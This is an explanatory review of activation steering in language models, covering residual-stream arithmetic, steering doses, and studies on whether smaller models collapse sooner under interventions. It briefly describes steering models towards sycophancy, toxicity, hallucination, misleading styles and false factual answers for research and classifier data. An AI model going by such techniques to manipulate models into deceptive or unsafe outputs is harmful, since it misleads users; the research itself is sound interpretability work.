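# Why smaller language models often break under activation interventions

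## How activation interventions work and what tolerance means

An activation intervention is a change to a language model's internal vectors while the model runs. It alters the numbers that one part of the network passes to the next, but not the trained weights. Researchers use these edits to make a model refuse more or fewer requests, to shift the mood of its writing, or to test whether an internal direction causes a behaviour. The usual name for this in the literature is activation steering. Choosing the strength is a persistent difficulty, because a weak edit has no visible effect and a strong one can cause collapse, where the output is repetitive, cut short or senseless.

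Model size seems to matter, but reports differ. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) found that models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (trained weights) stayed coherent at every setting, while two models with 3 billion often produced incoherent text. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) found no significant trend with size in the strength of the intended effect across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Both results can be true because the first concerns damage to the output, not the strength of the intended effect.

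### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. Most current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron works on each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector; each adds its output to it:

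h(next) = h + block(Norm(h))

Here h is the token's current vector, called its activation, and Norm is a rescaling step. After the last layer, the model converts h into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels that information, so a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 15 normally reaches layer 30, along with whatever the layers in between have computed from it.

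The number of entries in h is the model's width. The Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters has a width of 2,048 and 16 layers, according to *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists a width of 4,096 and 32 layers for the 8-billion-parameter model, and a width of 16,384 and 126 layers for the 405-billion-parameter model. Width grows much more slowly than parameter count across these models, since the largest has about 400 times as many parameters as the smallest but only eight times the width.

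The rescaling step in most recent open models is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper replacement for an older method:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²) / n)

Here n is the width, g is a trained list of scaling factors, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Doubling every entry of h also doubles RMS(h), so the result is unchanged. Before scaling by g, every normalized activation has length √n, which is 64 for a width of 4,096.

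RMSNorm rescales the copy of the residual stream that enters each block, so the block responds to the activation's direction but not its length. The effect of a steering vector therefore depends on its size relative to the activation it is added to. The stream itself keeps its length, and the longer it is, the less later blocks can change its direction, because their outputs make up a smaller share of the sum.

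### Finding a direction and pushing along it

A steering vector usually comes from a comparison. The experimenter collects one set of texts that shows the wanted behaviour and another that shows its absence or its opposite, runs both through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

This is the difference of means. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged over hundreds of contrasting pairs, because a vector from a single pair is very noisy. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) used 256 pairs and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. Some papers, including *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025), write the vector as the mean of the pairwise differences, which equals the difference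 of means when every positive text has a negative partner.

The subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets, wanted or not. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) suggests that a raw difference of means includes components that only correlate with the concept, so part of the intervention acts along directions the model never uses.

Dividing v by its own length gives a direction s of length 1. Three edits are common. Addition moves the activation along s by a chosen amount α:

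h′ = h + αs

Removal projects the activation onto everything at right angles to s, which deletes whatever the activation had in that direction:

h′ = h − (s·h)s

Rotation turns the activation within a plane. Let b₁ and b₂ be two perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the plane, with b₁ equal to s, and let p be the part of h that lies in the plane. The edit takes p out and puts back a vector of the same length at a chosen angle θ:

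h′ = h − p + |p| (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

The rest of h and the total length of h do not change. Vu and Nguyen, who proposed this method, show that the other two edits are special cases of it when the length is fixed. Addition is then a rotation of less than 180 degrees in the plane that contains h and s, and removal is a rotation that leaves the activation at 90 degrees to s.

Addition also changes the length of h, which may matter despite RMSNorm. Aparin and Gaintseva separated the effects of direction and length in seven models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Simple classifiers could identify a concept about as well from an activation's direction alone as from the full vector, but hardly better than chance from its length, so the concept is encoded in the direction. Yet when they turned activations strongly towards a concept, letting the length grow by 20 percent gave lower perplexity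 than keeping it fixed. (Perplexity rises as a model assigns less probability to the tokens that actually come next.) The improvement reached a factor of 1.8 in some cases, with little change in the steering effect. They hypothesize that when the length is fixed and the concept takes up most of it, too little room is left for the rest of the context.

### Dose

The natural measure of an intervention's strength is its dose, the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation. Wu and colleagues include the dose in the formula for the edit, h′ = h + c‖h‖s, where h is the activation, ‖h‖ is its length and c is the dose.

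In this example, the activation has length 100 and the steering direction is at right angles to it, so the token starts with none of the concept. Steering turns the activation by an angle equal to the arctangent of the dose. The last column shows how much of the original activation the next block receives after RMSNorm resets the length, ignoring the factors g.

| Length of push | Dose | New length | Angle of turn | Original content left |
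|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 100.1 | 2.9° | 99.9% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 111.8 | 26.6° | 89% |
| 100 | 1 | 141.4 | 45° | 71% |

A push of 5 barely changes the activation. With a push of 100, the next block receives equal amounts of the steering vector and the original activation, and the information the token carried about the text is reduced to 71 percent of its former strength. The effect also depends on the starting angle. If the activation is at 60 degrees to s, a push of 100 towards s turns it by only 30 degrees, while the same push in the opposite direction turns it by 60.

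The other two edits also have doses, but the experimenter does not set them directly. Removal subtracts a vector of length |s·h|, so its dose is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between h and s. Rotation can displace the activation by at most twice the length of p. If only 30 of the 100 units lie in the plane, the dose cannot exceed 0.6 at any angle.

Many papers report α in raw units instead, which makes it hard to compare across models. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, measured average activation lengths near the middle of four models of similar size: 9.4 in Llama-3.1-8B, 10.4 in Mistral-7B, 267 in Qwen2.5-7B and 403 in Gemma-2-9B. A raw push of 10 is thus a dose of about 1.06 in the Llama model and 0.025 in the Gemma model. This difference alone can create or hide an apparent effect of model size. Activation length also grows with depth and differs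 from token to token, so the same raw push gives different doses even within one model.

### Steerability, tolerance and the usable range

Steerability is how much a given dose changes the target behaviour. Tolerance is the largest dose a model can take before its general output degrades. The usable range covers the doses that change the behaviour without degrading general output.

In a hypothetical comparison of three models, Model A shows the target behaviour from a dose of 0.1 and stays fluent up to 0.8. Model B also shows it from 0.1 but degrades at 0.15, so it is easy to steer but also easy to break. Model C doesn't show the behaviour until 0.5 but degrades at 0.3, so it has no usable range. An experimenter who tries only a dose of 0.12 would see no difference between A and B. One who tries only 0.6 would find both B and C degraded and might conclude that neither can be steered, even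 though B works at doses between 0.1 and 0.15.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) makes a similar distinction using terms from pharmacology. Potency refers to the dose at which half the effect appears, and coherent efficacy to whether the output still makes sense at that dose. In ordinary chat, the half-effect doses range from about 5 for Llama-3.1-8B to about 2,320 for Gemma-3-12B. These doses are in raw units specific to each model, so the range doesn't measure how steerable the models are.

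Tolerance also depends on what counts as damage. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.30 between the coherence of individual answers and their accuracy, in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Since that accounts for only roughly 9 percent of the variation, a model can stay fluent while its answers become less accurate. A test can also fail to detect damage. Bhandari and Wade found that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stayed flat at every strength when they applied the intervention only to the last token of the prompt, but fell from 0.80 to 0.36 when they applied it to every token.

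A model's tolerance also varies by direction. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports results for five traits in a single model. Two had a clear range of strengths between weak effect and collapse. One got worse at middling strengths and then settled into a new pattern, and for the remaining two no strength produced the intended behaviour. The paper also gives weaker evidence that direction matters beyond magnitude. It contrasts a vector that the model tolerated at a multiplier of 3 with one that it did not, but the second vector was 2.7 times as long, so the same multiplier gave a larger push.

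A fair comparison between models therefore has to hold something other than the raw strength of the push constant. Bhandari and Wade match the behavioural effect and then compare the loss of accuracy on maths problems. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instead searches for the strength at which coherence reaches a set target, then compares the trait scores there. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) scales each push by the average activation length and separately records the strengths at which output starts to degrade, which comes close to measuring tolerance directly.

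### The shape of the curve

As researchers raise the dose, the target effect usually rises, peaks and falls. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from pirate talk to sycophancy, and had another model score the answers. Trait scores peaked at low to moderate strengths for most behaviours, although a few formatting habits scored higher with stronger steering. Coherence and relevance dropped steadily from the start and approached zero at the largest strengths. Wu and colleagues found the same rise and fall in the target effect when they measured the dose in relative units, so the pattern is not an artifact of using raw coefficients.

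Some curves end more abruptly. Bhandari and Wade steered models towards shorter reasoning and cut its length by 12 to 30 percent, depending on the model, then saw sudden failure. In Pinto's test of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model running as a tool-using agent, the effect was nearly complete at a raw dose of 30 but absent at 43, by which point the output had lost coherence. A curve fitted to those points put the half-effect dose beyond the collapse, and Pinto discarded the result.

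Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer a mathematical account. They study a stripped-down model with no layers between the steered vector and the output, and assume that it has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. In that setting a push of αv multiplies the probability of each token z by a factor that depends on how strongly the token goes with the concept:

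new p(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(αM(z))

M(z) is the average log-probability of token z in the positive texts minus its average in the negative ones. The peaks arise because the probabilities must again add up to 1 after the multiplication. A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the current average M across the model's predictions. That average increases with α, and once it passes the token's M, the token's probability starts to fall.

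Suppose a model has three possible next tokens: "ecstatic" with M = 2 and a probability of 1 percent, "happy" with M = 1 and 9 percent, and "table" with M = 0 and 90 percent. At α = 2.25, each has about a third of the probability. At α = 4, "ecstatic" has 84 percent and "happy" has fallen to 14 percent, so the model is on topic but close to repeating one word.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow such a bump, and that tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones. They call the range between the two peaks a sweet spot, where the concept dominates but the probability is not yet concentrated on a handful of tokens. They also prove that the model's prediction error, its cross-entropy, grows with the square of α near zero. This partly explains why steering works. For small pushes, the effect on the concept is proportional to α, so halving the push halves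 the effect but quarters the added error.

A derivation for real transformers shows that as α grows without limit, the normalised activation approaches the normalised steering vector. In that limit the output no longer depends on the prompt, so the error stops rising.

The theory predicts that the total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve and stays high, but Bas and Novak saw trait scores rise and then fall. Differences in scoring probably explain much of this apparent conflict. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge model to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a senseless sentence, while Bas and Novak asked how far an answer exhibits the trait. A page that only repeats the word "ecstatic" would meet the first criterion but score poorly on the second.

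The experiments covered eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 with 8 billion, the largest tested. The bumps and the error curves appeared throughout, and the S-shape appeared in most cases. In the theory, the formula for new p(z) contains the training probabilities and the strength but not the model's width, so two perfectly trained models of different sizes would have identical curves. If small models do break sooner, the cause must be something the simplified model leaves out, such as imperfect learning, normalisation or the layers that come after the push.

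## What happens when models of different sizes are steered

Whether small models break sooner is hard to establish. A good test would steer several sizes of one model family at the same dose and measure both how far the behaviour moved and how much the output degraded. The closest studies each miss part of this. Some hold the raw steering strength constant, some tune it separately for each model, and many score the target behaviour without checking whether the text still makes sense.

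### Small models that break sooner

Vu and Nguyen tested their method, which rotates activations to a chosen angle within a plane, on six chat models. These were Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. The researchers applied the rotation before every attention block and every multilayer perceptron, and moved the target angle around the full circle in steps of 10 degrees.

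The basic, non-adaptive version of the method rotates the activation of every token. Under this version, the two 3-billion-parameter models often became incoherent, while the four larger models did not. The incoherence occurred over a wide range of angles, and phrases in other languages appeared even though the prompts were in English. Vu and Nguyen measured the damage by computing the perplexity of the steered text under the same model without steering. For the small Qwen model, perplexity stayed well above normal over more than half of the circle. The small Llama model was less damaged, with perplexity that was unstable but closer to normal.

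An adaptive version largely fixed this by turning only activations that already pointed partly towards the steering direction. Perplexity became lower and steadier, and five of the six models broadly kept their accuracy on six short benchmarks of 100 questions each. The exception was Qwen2.5 3B, whose accuracy fell on all six between 160 and 280 degrees. Part of its drop on maths problems occurred because the model often found the right number but did not present it in the format the strict scoring rule required. The small models could evidently tolerate most of these angles on some tokens, so the breakdown depends on which tokens are edited as well as on the angle and the size of the model.

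Every model got the same angles, but the interventions may not have been equally strong, because the share of an activation that lies in the plane of rotation can differ between models. Another test in the paper's appendix comes closer to equal strength by using a plane that contains both the activation and the steering direction, as in ordinary addition. The whole activation then rotates, and the angle largely determines how much of the original content remains. If an activation starts at right angles to the steering direction, a target angle of 30 degrees leaves half of it, whatever the size of the model.

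This edit is much harsher, even in the adaptive version. The table gives the highest perplexity each model reached on the circle.

| Model | Without steering | Peak, fixed plane | Peak, plane of addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.6 | 4.0 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.6 | 2.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.2 | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0 | 17.2 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 15.7 | 62.2 |
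| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 2.3 | 35.1 |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the harsh edit harms the largest model least, which fits the claim that small models break sooner. The Llama pair shows the reverse, with perplexity peaking almost twice as high in the 8-billion-parameter model as in the 3-billion one. Under the milder edit, the largest model is the only one whose perplexity nearly doubles, which is also unexpected.

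Peak perplexity describes only the worst angle, though, and perplexity misses some kinds of collapse. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steered models with 1 billion parameters repeated the same word and still had low perplexity, because repetition is easy to predict. In the harsh test, the Llama 3B model's perplexity averaged 3.7 over the circle, far below its normal 15.0. The model may have been repeating itself, or just giving a different, more predictable kind of answer.

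*Mind the Performance Gap* compares two models that are much further apart in size, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. The study tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour in plain words, and the tool generates texts that do and do not show it. The tool then uses a sparse autoencoder (a separate network trained to split activations into many simpler components) to find features that distinguish the two sets of texts, and sets those features to new values. The researchers steered each model towards 14 styles, such as humorous, formal or misleading, while it reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. GPT-4o-mini then rated how coherent the reasoning was and how well it showed the style.

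| Condition | Accuracy, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Coherence, 8B | Coherence, 70B | Style, 8B | Style, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style requested | 64.1% | 85.5% | 4.57 | 4.95 | 2.78 | 3.09 |
| Style requested in the prompt | 66.2% | 86.9% | 4.62 | 4.94 | 2.98 | 3.11 |
| Auto Steer | 46.3% | 73.4% | 2.24 | 3.89 | 3.34 | 3.57 |

The paper's headline figures show that accuracy was lower with steering than with asking for the style, at 46 percent instead of 66 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 73 percent instead of 87 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Compared with making no style request, steering lowered accuracy by 17.8 points in the smaller model and 12.1 in the larger one. The difference between the models is clearer in coherence, which fell by 2.33 points in the smaller model and 1.05 in the larger one on a scale with a maximum of 5.

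The study did not match the strength of steering across models. Auto Steer optimises its edits separately for each model, and the paper does not report their size relative to the activations. The style scores are a rough substitute. Steering raised them by 0.56 points in the small model and 0.48 in the large one, but the small model lost more than twice as much coherence. The extra damage therefore does not come from a much stronger effect on the target behaviour.

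This is better evidence of low tolerance than the raw losses are, but it comes from a single pair of models from different releases. Each model also needs its own sparse autoencoder. If the small model's autoencoder was worse, edits made with it could do more damage for reasons mostly unrelated to the model's tolerance.

The effect of steering also depends on the style, which the averages don't show. Steering towards an educational tone left the small model with 24.7 percent accuracy, about what guessing would give on four-option questions, and the large model with 62.0 percent. A motivational tone reduced even the large model's accuracy to 36.3 percent. Some of these errors are failures to answer, since the researchers counted a response as wrong if it lacked a properly marked answer.

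### Larger models that are harder to move

A model that keeps its coherence under steering may simply be responding less to the push. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, compared the response of the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They computed a difference-of-means vector at every layer of each model and added it at that layer to every token. Then they recorded how far the model's choice between two written answers shifted. The best layer lay about 40 percent of the way through the network. The shift there shrank with size, and the researchers summarised the decline with a curve:

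y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

Here y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions.

The curve has three adjustable numbers and the study has only three model sizes, so a close fit is no evidence that the relationship is exponential. The formula gives effects of about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion, so almost the entire decline falls between the two smaller sizes. Below about 2.3 billion parameters, the formula gives values above 1. These are impossible if y is a change in probability, as the paper's description of its plots suggests, so the curve is unreliable for small models.

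Ali and colleagues did not match steering strength across model sizes either. They set the length of each vector from the contrasting examples, not from the activations it was added to. If the 70-billion-parameter model's activations are longer relative to these vectors, that model was steered less strongly. The researchers suspect that the extra computation in a larger model weakens the vector's effect, but they did not test this. The 7-billion-parameter model may have both shifted the most and been the closest to collapse, but the experiment could not have detected this because it scored only the choice of answer, not free text.

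A newer comparison also favours the smaller model. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 towards unfaithful, toxic, hallucinated and sycophantic answers, to produce training data for classifiers that detect such text. They built vectors in four ways, tried ten strengths for each, and added the vector to the latest token at every layer. One model scored how well each answer showed the trait, another scored its coherence, and a formula measured the variety of its vocabulary.

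The researchers combined these scores into a harmonic mean, an average that is low whenever any one score is low. On this measure, the 7-billion-parameter model did significantly better in 8 of the 16 combinations of trait and method, and the 32-billion-parameter model did significantly better in 2. The other 6 were inconclusive.

The smaller model's higher combined score does not necessarily contradict the idea that small models break sooner, because the score mixes steerability with tolerance. The smaller model also scored higher on the trait alone, so it may have done better overall because steering changed its behavior more, rather than because it tolerated steering better. Both models received the same ten multipliers, with no adjustment for activation length. If this gave the 32-billion-parameter model a lower dose relative to its activations, that could produce the same pattern.

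When the researchers steered towards hallucination with vectors of length 1, the correlation between strength and coherence was −0.46 in the smaller model and −0.18 in the larger one, which is consistent with the larger model receiving a lower dose. Stronger steering also mostly shortened the answers of the 7-billion-parameter model and lengthened those of the 32-billion-parameter model. Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion about size to the OLMo 7-billion-parameter model because they tested one family at two sizes.

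Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) report the opposite trend. In *Aggregate and conquer*, they steered models towards a wide range of concepts, from programming languages to Shakespearean English. They later wrote that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", as quoted in UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements*.

Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Beaglehole and colleagues add a vector at every layer, while Ali and colleagues add one at a single layer. Beaglehole and colleagues also search for a suitable strength for each concept and model, which tests whether any strength works. The Llama 2 experiment instead measures the effect of one fixed strength. A large model that needs a stronger intervention would do badly at that fixed strength but could still do well under a search. The quoted remark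 also ties size to age, and newer models differ from older ones in their training too.

Steering is unlikely to stop working entirely as models grow. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the number of steerable concepts in the Pythia family rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion. Wu and colleagues found effects clearly above zero in all five of their models between 24 and 72 billion parameters.

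### A usable range that narrows with size

If larger models need stronger steering than smaller ones but break down at about the same strength, their usable range is narrower. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, describes a small, relevant experiment on Google's Gemma 3 models. The author asked the models what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon) and tried to steer them into answering "owl". The steering vector was the difference between the activations at the words "owl" and "hawk" in one sentence about the bird. At each strength, the author recorded the share of answers that contained "owl" and, separately, the score on five simple Python problems. The usable range lies between the strength that produces the wrong answer and the strength that ruins the code.

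The range of steering strengths at which a model gave the wrong answer while staying coherent narrowed as the models got larger. The largest models had no such range, because they became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

The advantage of this design over the others is that the order of the wrong answer and the collapse doesn't depend on the unit of strength, so the result holds even if the same raw strength affects each model differently. The design can't show why the range between them closed. The larger models may have degraded at lower strengths, which would mean they tolerate less steering, or the false answer may have needed stronger steering, which would not.

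The evidence is also very limited. Only one factual question was tested on models of every size. Two more, about a capital city and a planet, were tested only on the three smaller models, where the order was the same. The capability score is based on five Python problems, so one failed program changes it by 20 points. Each vector came from a single pair of words, which makes it noisy.

A false fact may also be an unusually hard target. The author suspects that larger models recall facts through circuits that spread across more layers and withstand noise better. Larger models would then be hard to steer into this particular error, but not hard to steer in general. Readers of the post raised other doubts. One suggested that larger models arrange their activations in more complex shapes, so that a straight push lands outside the region the model normally uses. Another recommended steering at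 more layers and asking more varied questions. A commenter who had tested a method that works through the model's weights reported a contrary result, with no clear limit from size in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

### Comparisons with no simple order

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested many more models, 36 from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of their three methods edit activations, and both try to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a single vector. To build a function vector for a task such as giving the opposite of a word, the experimenter runs prompts with ten solved examples, averages the output of each of the attention heads that matter most for the task, and sums these averages. The experimenter then adds the vector to the residual stream. A task vector is the whole activation at one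 layer from a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the activation at that layer in a new prompt without examples.

The researchers ran 11 such tasks, including past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared each model's accuracy after each edit with the same model's accuracy when given five examples. The table gives the share of model-task combinations that reached at least half, at least 90 percent, or all of the five-example accuracy.

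| Method | Half | 90 percent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

The search covered the layer, the strength and the number of attention heads. It more than doubled the share of combinations that reached 90 percent, so testing only the default settings would have made many steerable models look unsteerable.

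Size explained little of what remained. For function vectors, Da Silva and colleagues saw almost no pattern across models. They also checked the number of layers, the width, the attention heads, the vocabulary and several other design choices, and found none that accounted for the failures. (Gemma 2 9B behaved unlike the rest, which they link to its training on the outputs of another model.)

Task vectors worked more consistently in larger models, and all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters did decently with them. This may be the fairer comparison of sizes, because each task vector comes from the same layer of the same model it is inserted into, so its length should suit that model without tuning. But the study measured only success at the tasks, so it is evidence about steerability rather than tolerance.

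The third method, DoLa, adjusts the output probabilities by contrasting the last layer with an earlier one, without changing the activations. It didn't work better on large models either. On a test of truthfulness, it clearly improved two of the seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and none of the three with about 70 billion.

Even models of equal size differ a good deal. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) towards and away from seven target behaviours, which makes 56 combinations. For each combination, Raj looked for the setting with the largest effect that kept the loss on each of three benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then tested that setting, unchanged, on new questions. It passed if the behaviour still moved the right way and every benchmark stayed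 within the limit, both with 95 percent confidence.

| Allowed loss | Combinations with a usable setting | Settings that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The ranking of the models depended on the budget. With a budget of 1 point, four of Mistral's five settings passed and none of Llama 2's three did. With 3 points, Mistral had the lowest pass rate, 8 of 14, and Qwen2.5 had the highest, 12 of 14. Some failures under the 1-point budget may be statistical, because a confidence interval from a limited number of questions can extend past 1 point even when the true loss is smaller.

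Some of the damage also didn't show up in the benchmarks. Settings chosen under the 3-point budget raised perplexity on ordinary text by 6.6 percent on average. They also lowered accuracy on a set of 64 maths problems by an average of 10.2 points, although only 14 of the 56 individual drops were statistically clear. Raj reports doses relative to average activation length, and larger doses generally came with larger rises in prediction error (rank correlation 0.82).

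Raj generated 288 sets of three open-ended responses, one steered in each direction and one unsteered. In 12 sets, at least one response reached the 4,096-token limit before finishing, and all 12 sets came from Llama 3.1.

None of these differences can come from parameter count, and a size effect has to be larger than them to stand out. Two models from different families, or from different generations of one family, could differ this much at equal size. That weakens any conclusion drawn from one small model and one large one, including the comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.3 70B. Very small models vary as well. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* found that Gemma 2 2B stayed coherent at a strength that drove a Llama 3.2 model to a perplexity of 1,870.

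*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work by Soo and colleagues, who found that steering effectiveness varied non-linearly with model size, and by Miehling and colleagues, who found that larger models are not necessarily more steerable.

### Steerability and tolerance side by side

Most of the evidence suggests that smaller models tolerate less steering before they break, but it comes from few models, and the Llama pair in the harsh rotation test contradicts it. Studies disagree on whether smaller models are easier or harder to steer. Wu and colleagues made the only comparison in this section that used relative doses across a full range of model sizes, and they found no clear trend.

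| Quantity | Study | Models | Doses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Vu and Nguyen, fixed plane, non-adaptive | Six, 3B to 14B | Same angles, doses not matched | Both 3B models often incoherent over a wide arc, larger ones coherent |
| Tolerance | Vu and Nguyen, plane of addition, adaptive | The same six | Roughly matched | Peak perplexity falls with size in Qwen2.5 but rises in Llama |
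| Tolerance | *Mind the Performance Gap* | Llama 8B and 70B | Not matched, similar gain in style | 8B loses more than twice as much coherence |
| Tolerance | Raj | Four, 7B to 8B | Relative doses reported, chosen per model | Large differences at equal size |
| Steerability | Ali and colleagues | Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B | Not matched | Effect shrinks with size |
| Steerability | UC San Diego, on the work of Beaglehole and colleagues | Open models of several sizes | Tuned per model | Newer and larger models more steerable |
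| Steerability | Wu and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Relative to activation length | No clear trend |
| Steerability | Da Silva and colleagues | 36, 1.5B to 70B | Tuned for function vectors, set by the model for task vectors | Almost no pattern for function vectors, task vectors steadier from 13B |
| Both combined | Deshpande and colleagues | OLMo 2 at 7B and 32B | Same multipliers, doses not matched | 7B better in 8 of 16 cases, 32B in 2 |
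| Usable range | *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* | Gemma 3, several sizes | Matching not needed | Range narrows with size, then disappears |

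## How units, layers and metrics create or hide a size effect

When Wu and colleagues steered five Qwen3 models in the conventional way, with raw coefficients at a fixed layer, the effect grew with each increase in model size. When they used relative doses and chose the layer more carefully, they could no longer detect a trend. Many of the comparisons described so far used raw strengths or hand-picked layers, so their trends may also come from how the effect was measured.

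### The 17-model audit

Wu and colleagues tested whether reported similarities between language models and brains survive stricter measurement, using 17 open models from five developers, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Concept steering was one of their four test cases. For each of 24 concepts, such as Paris or freedom, they averaged the activations for a few sentences about it and subtracted the average activations for ten neutral sentences. They then added this vector while the model read six neutral prompts.

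The effect was measured as a contrast between two sets of words. For Paris, this contrast was the rise in the log-probability of words such as "Eiffel" and "French", minus the rise for words linked to a paired control, Tokyo. A concept passed if its own vector raised the contrast, the control's vector reversed it, and random vectors did not raise it.

The conventional analysis used the raw vector, one coefficient, one layer and the probability of the first target token. By this measure, the effect rose steadily as model size increased from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and a researcher could have reported that steerability emerges with scale.

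The unit is part of the problem because the raw vector's length ranged from 12 to 27 percent of the activation's length across the five models. The same coefficient therefore gave one model more than twice the relative dose of another. But the percentage went up and down as model size increased, so the unit alone can't explain a steady rise with size.

To separate the causes, Wu and colleagues kept the contrast measure and the 24 concepts constant. They varied whether doses were raw or relative, and whether the operating point (layer and dose) was fixed or chosen using different concepts from the ones used to score it. To choose it, they searched over layers and doses using three-quarters of the concepts, scored the best setting on the remaining quarter, and rotated until they had scored every concept. This keeps a setting from scoring well just because it suited the concepts used to choose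 it.

None of the four combinations showed a significant trend. Raw doses at a fixed operating point gave a slope of +0.22 per doubling of model size (95 percent interval −0.02 to +0.62). Relative doses with a held-out choice gave +0.31 (−2.87 to +4.05). Wu and colleagues conclude that the apparent trend disappears when any one of three choices is corrected: raw doses, a fixed operating point or first-token probability. The results support a weaker claim, because the first interval only just includes zero and the second slope is larger but far less certain, so a real trend could still exist.

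First-token probability can distort a comparison even when the doses match, because the same change in odds moves a probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. If steering multiplies a word's odds by ten, a probability of 0.1 percent rises to 1 percent, while a probability of 10 percent rises to 53 percent. If larger models already give the target word a higher probability, they will look much easier to steer. This may contribute to the trend in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, where the average change in probability grew from 0.011 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.037 in the largest. The number of steerable concepts in that study levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

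The next table shows how much the choice of layer and dose matters in Qwen3. The fixed setting was a dose of 1, applied two-thirds of the way through the layers.

| Model size | Pass rate, fixed setting | Pass rate, held-out choice | Average effect, held-out choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% | +9.4 |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% | +17.2 |
| 4B | 25% | 79% | +6.9 |
| 8B | 50% | 79% | +13.2 |
| 14B | 25% | 75% | +13.1 |

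Most of the difference comes from the layer. Every model did best about 80 percent of the way through, and the fixed layer was too shallow for all of them. The fixed-setting results alone could therefore mislead a reader into concluding that steering fails in larger models. The two pass rates are not directly comparable, though. The fixed-setting figures are all multiples of one-eighth, so they probably come from the paper's initial set of eight concepts, where a single concept changes the rate by 12.5 points.

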